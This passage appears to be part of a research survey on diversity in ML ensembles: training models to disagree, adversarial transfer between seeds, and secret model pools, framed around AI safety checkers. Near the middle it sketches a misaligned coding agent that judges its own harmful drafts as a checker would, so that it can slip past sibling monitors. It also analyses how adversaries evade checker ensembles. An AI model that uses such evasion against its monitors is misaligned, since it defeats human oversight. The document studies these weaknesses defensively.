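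A newer method, ACE, makes a weaker assumption (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*). The developer only has to guess a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules differ. With two heads, ACE finds the inputs on which the first head is most likely to answer no and the second yes, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the opposite pair of answers, and doesn't train the heads to disagree on the remaining inputs. The results still depend on the developer's guess. Across six image and text datasets, a version that assumed a share of at least 50% did best when the true share was 50% or more, but did poorly when it was lower.

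### Language models

Language models can also be trained on data in which two rules always agree. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a model trained to hack during cybersecurity challenges when its instructions tell it to. If the instruction appears only in those challenges, the model might learn to hack whenever a task looks like one, even without the instruction. When two features always agree in training, classifiers usually learn to follow the stronger one, so models trained from new seeds would probably follow it too.

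Daniels and colleagues made an early attempt to apply ACE to this kind of problem. They used a measurement-tampering benchmark, in which a detector must tell whether good readings reflect a good outcome or interference with the measurements. ACE was competitive without using the untrusted measurements. This task is closer to a safety checker's job than telling birds apart is, but it is only one benchmark.

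Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on reward models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. Their method, HyRe, adds a fixed random network to each head's output, which helps keep the heads different, and has no disagreement term. HyRe then uses a few labelled examples from a new task to weight each head in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of examples the head gets wrong. A head with one error counts about 20 times as much as a head with four.

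On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the original 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. The 100 heads scored 87.1% with equal weights and 89.7% after reweighting with ten labelled examples per task. Choosing the weights using the test answers would have raised the score to 93.1%, so the heads differed in useful ways that ten examples only partly exploited. At 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 94.0% to 95.0%. But on four datasets of comments, reviews and images from unfamiliar sources, reweighting was no better than equal weights. The researchers suspect that their heads captured differences in what people prefer, but not the rules those datasets required.

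### Disagreement without a better rule

Two models can disagree a great deal without either being right. In the colour and shape example, any two of the three wrong rules agree on at most one of the two unfamiliar pictures, and none of the three gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for N unfamiliar inputs with yes-or-no answers, there are always 2N − 1 sets of answers, any two of which agree on at most half the inputs, and none of which is more than 50% accurate, so a thousand inputs would allow 1,999 such models.

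The second model can also satisfy the disagreement term while relying on the same feature as the first. If the unlabelled pictures happen to have darker backgrounds, it can keep using colour and reverse its answer whenever the background is dark. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature, and they found that larger networks are more prone to this failure.

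The gradient penalty has a similar problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that two models can have unrelated gradients and still give the same answer to every natural picture, if their gradients differ only in directions in which natural pictures never vary, such as a change to one isolated pixel. They therefore added a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the variations found in real, unlabelled images.

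In practice, these methods often find useful rules because networks tend to learn some rules and not others. The results therefore also depend on the networks' architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues found that switching from the best combination of the two to the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Training more models didn't close the gap. With the second-best combination, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the Waterbirds task whether it trained two models or five. A developer committed to one architecture may therefore have one that doesn't suit these methods.

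A model trained to disagree with another can help detect unreliable answers even if its own answers are useless. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains models to match an existing model on familiar data and disagree with it on new data. If they disagree much more often on the new inputs than on familiar ones, the inputs have probably changed in a way that makes the existing model's answers unreliable. An operator could then send those inputs to a person without knowing which model is right.

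### What the second model gives up

Forcing a second model to disagree with the first adds errors wherever the first was right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unlabelled requests are dangerous. The first checker misses five of these and correctly passes all 990 harmless requests. If training makes a second checker disagree with the first on 100 requests, at most five of those disagreements can be corrections. The other 95 or more are new mistakes, mostly false alarms.

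Developers can limit this by weakening the penalty. The best value of α in Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments ranged from 1 down to one millionth, and they preferred small values when the unlabelled data resembled the training data. Ordinary accuracy can then fall only modestly. In one of their tests, an ensemble of four D-BAT models scored 91.2% on familiar photographs, compared with 92% for an ensemble of four ordinary models. However, choosing α takes labelled data and repeated training, which offsets some of the savings over sources of diversity that need more resources.

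The methods are also limited to rules that the network has enough information to represent. Heads on a frozen base model can't use a feature that the base model discarded, however strongly training pushes them to disagree.

Training models to disagree might help with some of the reward-model failures. In the example of five reward models that all kept rewarding longer summaries, a reward curve that eventually fell with length would have fitted the training data just as well. Penalizing agreement on very long summaries could produce such a curve, and people could identify it as the right one with a few ratings. Nobody seems to have tried this with an ensemble of reward models.

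Training models to disagree can't remove a structural flaw, such as a habit of accepting confident explanations when the labels reward it. DivDis, D-BAT and the gradient penalty all require each model to fit the labels, so they steer every model towards the flaw. Raising α until the second model starts to contradict the labels doesn't solve this, because the method has no information about which labels are wrong.

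## Seed diversity against an adaptive adversary

An input built to fool one model often fools others trained with the same recipe, so training checkers with different seeds gives limited protection against someone trying to get past them. An adversary can use everything it knows about the models to guide its search, unlike the training that leads to reward hacking.

### What the adversary knows

| The adversary knows | What it can do | What is still secret |
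|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the models | Try inputs that have fooled other models | The recipe and all the weights |
| The recipe | Train its own copies and attack those | All the weights |
| One sibling (a model from the same recipe) | Attack the sibling directly | The other models' weights |
| Every model | Search for an input that fools all of them at once | Nothing |

A surrogate is a model that the adversary holds and attacks in place of the real target. The transfer rate is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. A secret seed matters most when the adversary knows the recipe or one sibling, because the seed is the main thing it lacks. An adversary that starts with less knowledge can still train a surrogate to imitate a checker if it can see the checker's verdicts on inputs of its choice.

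He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static adversary, who is unaware of any defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Someone who holds a checker's weights could still be a static adversary if they attack it as though no other checker existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified. It also suggests running many attacks and scoring the defence on each input by the attack that does best there. A defence that stops each of two attacks on 80% of inputs may stop both on only 60%, if the two attacks succeed on different inputs.

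A hostile AI system made with the same recipe as its checkers can use itself as a surrogate for them. Suppose a company fine-tunes one base model into a coding agent and three checkers, and the agent turns out to be misaligned. The agent could draft several versions of a harmful script, judge each as a checker would, and submit the one that looks most innocent. It could try this even if the checkers' seeds were kept secret. The search would be cruder than those in the experiments below, because a deployed model normally can't do calculations on its own weights. The agent may also judge its drafts differently than a checker would.

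*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that language models fine-tuned from one base model inherit some of its weaknesses. Pretraining models separately may give the adversary a worse surrogate, since Chang and colleagues found that identically trained language models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

### Why an attack carries over

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is typically a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, which nevertheless make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation for why these images fool several models. They call a feature useful if it predicts the right answer on average, and robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst change allowed:

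useful: E[y f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

Here f(x) is the feature's value on input x, y is the right answer (+1 or −1), and δ is the adversary's change to the input. The shape of an animal's ears may be a robust feature. A faint texture in its fur may be just as predictive in ordinary photographs but fragile, because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it. Ordinary training encourages models to use both kinds of feature. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile features, so a change that reverses those features causes both models to make mistakes.

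Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry information. They altered each training photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the new training set looked full of mistakes. Yet a classifier trained on it did well on unaltered test photographs, so it must have learned from features that people don't see.

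Fragile features improve the held-out score, so models trained from different seeds tend to share them, as they would a structural flaw. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and some of those may vary more between seeds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, replied that fragile features are less general than this suggests. The features were useful to classifiers trained on labelled images, but of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. Li and colleagues describe them as shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, training two models on different objectives might reduce the fragile features they share, though the experiment measured how useful the features were, not how often attacks transfer. Models that differ only in their seed have the same objective,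 so they would still share the shortcuts.

### Transfer between ten seeds

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) directly measured how often attacks transfer between seeds. For each type of network, they trained ten classifiers with different seeds on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They tested attacks built on each classifier against the other nine, using only images that both the source and target classifiers had classified correctly before the attack.

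The standard attack in the table takes 40 steps that increase the classifier's loss, and never changes a pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. The minimal attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The wide-margin attack works the same way but continues until the classifier scores the wrong answer higher by a set amount. SGD and Adam are common methods for updating weights during training.

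| Classifiers | Standard attack | Minimal attack | Wide-margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 89.9% | 3.9% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 98.2% | 3.1% | 25.1% |
| VGG11, SGD | 58.6% | 6.3% | 95.1% |
| VGG11, Adam | 51.8% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization, SGD | 83.0% | 3.4% | 86.8% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization, Adam | 49.1% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Testing only minimal attacks would overstate how well a new seed works as a defence. A minimal attack stops just past the boundary where one classifier changes its answer, and the exact position of that boundary varies from seed to seed. For the ResNet-18 classifiers trained with SGD, the wide-margin attack changed images about 5.6 times as much as the minimal attack, and this raised the transfer rate from 4% to 83%.

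The low figures for Adam are less encouraging than they look, because a better attack might have transferred more often. On ResNet-18, the wide-margin attack changed images only about a quarter as much with Adam as with SGD, probably because it measures its margin in the classifier's own scores, whose scale depends on the training. On the VGG11 classifiers trained with Adam, the standard attack fooled the classifier it was built on for only about 3,300 images, compared with about 8,300 for the minimal attack.

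Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the starting weights have no significant effect on transfer, because the transfer rate varied little between pairs of seeds (a standard deviation of 1.1 points for ResNet-18 trained with SGD). This shows that no pair of seeds was unusually diverse, but a second seed can still help. A model trained from another seed resisted 10% of the standard attacks on ResNet-18 and 41% of those on VGG11.

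Changing the recipe sometimes helped more. Networks that received images with only one or two bits per colour were much harder to attack with images made for other networks. An ensemble of one ordinary ResNet-18 and two of these coarse-input networks was 8.4 times as accurate under attack as the ordinary network alone. But it was only 1.3 times as accurate as the one-bit network alone, so most of the gain came from the coarse inputs rather than from combining the networks.

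### How much harder it is to fool several models

A calculation with linear classifiers shows why the size of the change matters so much. Suppose an input is a distance m from the boundary of each of two classifiers, and let c be the cosine similarity between the directions in which their scores fall fastest. Moving the input a distance m in the first classifier's direction brings it to that classifier's boundary, but only c × m closer to the second's. To reach both boundaries by moving in that direction, the adversary has to move the input a distance m / c, which is 2m if c = 0.5 and 5m if c = 0.2.

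An adversary who knows both classifiers can choose a direction in between. If n classifiers all have similarity c with one another, the smallest change that reaches every boundary is

m × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

The fraction is the same as Hossain and colleagues' effective number of judges, with c in place of the correlation between errors. For two classifiers with c = 0.5, the adversary needs a change only 15% larger than for one. For an unlimited number of such classifiers, the change is still only 41% larger than for one. Ten classifiers with unrelated directions multiply the required change by about 3.2, but they don't rule the attack out.

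Real networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that an ensemble can help when something limits the adversary's changes. If the limit is 1.2m and c = 0.5, the adversary can fool two classifiers but not three. For photographs, the limit is usually what a person would notice. Someone attacking a safety checker has much more freedom, because they can rewrite a harmful script from scratch as long as it still does the damage.

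### Secret pools of models

In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) proposed training a pool of networks from different starting weights and keeping most of them secret. The adversary has full access to one network, including its weights. For each input, the defender either picks a network from the pool at random or takes a vote of the whole pool. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the adversary requires its samples to fool the network it knows by a wider margin.

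| Defence | No extra margin | Margin 5 | Margin 10 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The known network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Random choice from ten | 81.6% | 78.9% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| Majority vote of ten | 87.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 63.7% |
| Majority vote of fifty | 89.1% | 86.9% | 81.7% | 63.0% |

Without an attack, a single network scored about 84%. The pool therefore works very well against attacks with little margin, and still stops many of the stronger ones. But at the widest margin, adding forty more networks made no difference, which suggests that the networks share most of the remaining errors. These attacks also targeted one particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any error at all.

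The adversary in these tests attacked only the network it held. Zhou and colleagues also tried one that held ten networks from a pool of 100 and attacked them together. This took larger changes to the images, but it completely defeated the vote of those ten. The vote of another random ten from the pool resisted attacks made with no extra margin, but it did worse than a single network at margins of 5 or more.

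Zhou and colleagues argue that a defender can respond to a new surrogate by training more networks. But an adversary who knows the training recipe can also train more networks, and these will share whatever weaknesses the recipe produces in the defender's networks.

In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) build the random choice into one network. The network has two blocks, each with up to 30 interchangeable versions, and it picks a version of each at random whenever it runs. They observed that networks with different starting weights have different weak spots, so a reliable attack has to exploit a weakness common to every combination. Over several attack strengths, an ordinary network resisted 29% of standard attacks, while a switching network with 100 possible combinations resisted 61% and one with 900 resisted 70%. Most of the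 benefit came from the first hundred combinations, as one would expect if nearly all combinations share some weaknesses.

### Training ensembles to resist transfer

DivDis and D-BAT make models disagree on unlabelled inputs, with no adversary involved. Other methods train an ensemble specifically so that attacks on one member won't fool the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add a penalty on similar gradients:

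loss = average CE + λ log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

The sum covers all pairs of members, and gᵢ lists how much member i's loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The idea is close to the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. The exponential gives extra weight to the most similar pairs, which are the easiest to fool together.

They tested the method against an adversary that knows the data and architecture but not the weights, and that trains five surrogates of its own. This adversary cut the accuracy of five ordinary networks from 88.9% to 8.6%, so secret seeds and a combined decision gave them very little protection. With the penalty, the ensemble kept 50.0% accuracy under the most successful attack, though the penalty lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about five points.

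*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make networks differ in their lower-ranked answers while leaving each network's top answer alone. Given a photograph of a dog, one network might assign its leftover probability to "cat" and another to "frog". An attack that pushes the first network towards "cat" is then less likely to push the second the same way. The paper assumes an adversary who knows every network's weights.

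*TRS* (2021) retested both methods with a longer attack by an adversary who knows all the weights, and compared them with a new method. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two limits on how far the attack can change each pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Ensemble | Attack | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Pang and colleagues' test | 10 steps | 23.4% | 6.6% |
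| Pang and colleagues' method, their own test | 10 steps | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| Pang and colleagues' method, retested | 50 steps | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, retested | 50 steps | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Unrelated gradients only | 50 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *TRS* | 50 steps | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Differences in how each group trained its ensembles may explain some of the drop, but the longer attack probably caused much of it. Kariyappa and Qureshi's method kept 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.03 when the weights were secret, but 8% at a third of that limit when the adversary knew them.

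*TRS* also explains why unrelated gradients aren't enough. A gradient describes a model only very close to one input. Two models can have unrelated gradients there and still have boundaries that run close together a short distance away. The *TRS* method therefore also makes the models smoother, so that their gradients change slowly. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, the paper proves that the chance of an attack fooling both models is at most

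(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ℓ is the lowest loss either model has for the wrong answer on an unaltered input. ε is the largest change allowed, B is the largest size of the gradients, S is their highest cosine similarity, and β limits how fast they can change.

For example, let ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 5, εB = 1 and βε² = 2.5. The limit is 40% if the gradients can be identical (S = 1) and 25% if their similarity never exceeds zero (S = 0). Smoothing the models until βε² = 0.5 lowers these limits to 8.0% and 7.2%, so in this case smoothness helps far more than diversity.

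However, smoothness alone can weaken an ensemble. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), limiting how sharply each member's output can change makes the members individually more robust but also more alike, so attacks transfer between them more often. A developer who hardens every checker in the same way may face this problem.

### When the attack is designed for the defence

Ensembles of quite different defences have also failed against adaptive adversaries. One of the defences that He and colleagues attacked compares a classifier's outputs for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Its developers reported 99.7% accuracy at telling altered images from ordinary ones against static attacks on handwritten digits. He and colleagues searched for altered images that the classifier still got wrong after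 these treatments. The strongest colour reduction increased the average change they needed from 1.38 to 3.86, and smoothing didn't increase it. The combined alarm was not much harder to evade than colour reduction alone.

An adaptive adversary could also evade a combination of three detectors designed by separate groups, using changes only slightly larger than those needed to evade the best single detector. Adversarial examples transferred from one detector to another, even though they used different methods. Detectors that differ only in their seed have more in common than these three did.

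Developers often fail to find the adaptive attacks that break their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An operator therefore can't show that a group of checkers is secure by running a standard set of attacks on it.

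*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) supports a similar view. It evaluates systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, a task closer to a safety checker's job than sorting photographs is. The ensembles did well on ordinary traffic, but on the test set for transferred attacks their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 0.87, lower than that of some individual detectors.

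Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many different attacks an adversary needs to compromise most of a group of models:

SAR = (fewest inputs that together fool the required share of models) / (number of models)

Suppose an adversary wants to fool nine of ten checkers. SAR is 0.1 if one input fools all nine, and 0.9 if the adversary needs nine inputs because each fools only one checker. The ten checkers could have the same individual failure rates in both cases.

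One study compared three groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. The first group differed only in starting weights, the second also differed in training data and settings, and the third differed in architecture as well. The third group had a substantially higher SAR than the other two. Its members were more accurate, averaging 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the first group. They may have been harder to fool individually, so diversity might not account for the whole difference in SAR.

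Training on a common teacher reduced this advantage. After 20 varied classifiers learned from one teacher's labels, an attacker needed fewer attacks to compromise 85% of them, although each classifier was about as easy to attack as before. Estimated SAR was also lower in groups of language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude than in the groups of models they were made from. This is another reason not to train checkers on each other's outputs.

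Some current tests still use a weak adversary. *CEAR* (2026) presents a method for training diverse ensembles and measures transfer by attacking one network at a time. An adversary who attacks the networks together could do better. *CEAR* also reports certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which the ensemble is mathematically guaranteed to be correct under every change up to a given size. This guarantee holds however clever the adversary is, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

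Even routine settings can make a defence look stronger than it is. Some transfer attacks resize images by default, and *The Scissors Effect* (2026) shows that this can weaken attacks built on robust surrogates. The choice of surrogates also matters, because an adversary can use diversity too. A review of transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), found that ensembles of variants of one surrogate, which take little compute to make, tend to do worse than other ensembles, largely because the variants are too alike.

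### A game with two defenders

How the operator combines the checkers matters only if no available attack fools them all. Suppose there are two checkers, A and B, and the adversary has one attack that fools only A and another that fools only B. The table shows how often the adversary's best attack succeeds before and after it finds a third attack that fools both checkers.

| Defence | Each attack fools one checker | An attack that fools both is available |
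|---|---|---|
| Always use A, and the adversary knows it | 100% | 100% |
| Pick A or B at random for each input | 50% | 100% |
| Run both, and either can raise the alarm | 0% | 100% |

Picking one of the two checkers at random uses no more compute than running a single checker, and it stops half the attacks that fool only one of them, even if the adversary knows both models perfectly. Running both uses twice as much compute and stops all of these attacks. Neither scheme stops an attack that fools both checkers.

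If the adversary finds an attack that fools both checkers with probability q, and otherwise uses one that fools only one, it succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)/2 against a random choice and q against two alarms. With q = 0.1, these probabilities are 55% and 10%. The transfer rates in *TREND* can stand in for q if the adversary builds its attack on one seed and ignores the other. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the standard attack would succeed 95% of the time against a random choice of seed and 90% against two alarms. The minimal attack would succeed 52% and 4% of the time. An adversary who attacked both seeds together could raise these figures.

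Two image classifiers fooled by the same photograph may give different wrong labels, which the operator can treat as a warning. Two checkers that label inputs only "safe" or "dangerous" give no such warning when they miss the same attack, because both label it "safe".

In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) sort altered images by whether they fool both, one or neither of two networks. They average the networks' probabilities and point out that fooling one network can then be enough to fool the pair. For example, if checker A is 99% sure that a dangerous input is safe and checker B is 70% sure that it is dangerous, the average gives a 64.5% chance that it is safe. A rule that rejects any input flagged by either checker would have caught it.

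### Comparison with memory-layout randomization

Operating systems already use easily generated random differences as a defence. Address space layout randomization puts a program's code and data at different memory addresses when the program starts. Many attacks need the address of a particular piece of code, so an attack prepared for one layout usually fails on another. With 28 bits of randomness, a blind guess is right about once in 268 million tries. A wrong guess often crashes the program, which may alert someone, so the attacker has to learn the layout, for example through a second bug that reveals an address.

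A 32-bit training seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, but the adversary often doesn't need to know which one the defender used. At a 90% transfer rate, an attack built on one seed's model would work on the models from about 3.9 billion other seeds. Even a minimal attack with a 3.9% transfer rate would work on the models from roughly 165 million, which gives the adversary far better odds than guessing a memory address.

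Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare similar AI models to a network of computers running identical software, where one exploit can compromise every machine. Randomizing the memory layout helps those computers because it changes the addresses the exploit relies on. But a new training seed usually doesn't remove the fragile features that a transferred attack relies on, since those come from the data. A seed is also much harder to replace if the adversary gets hold of the model, because the checker must be trained again, whereas a program gets a new layout by restarting.
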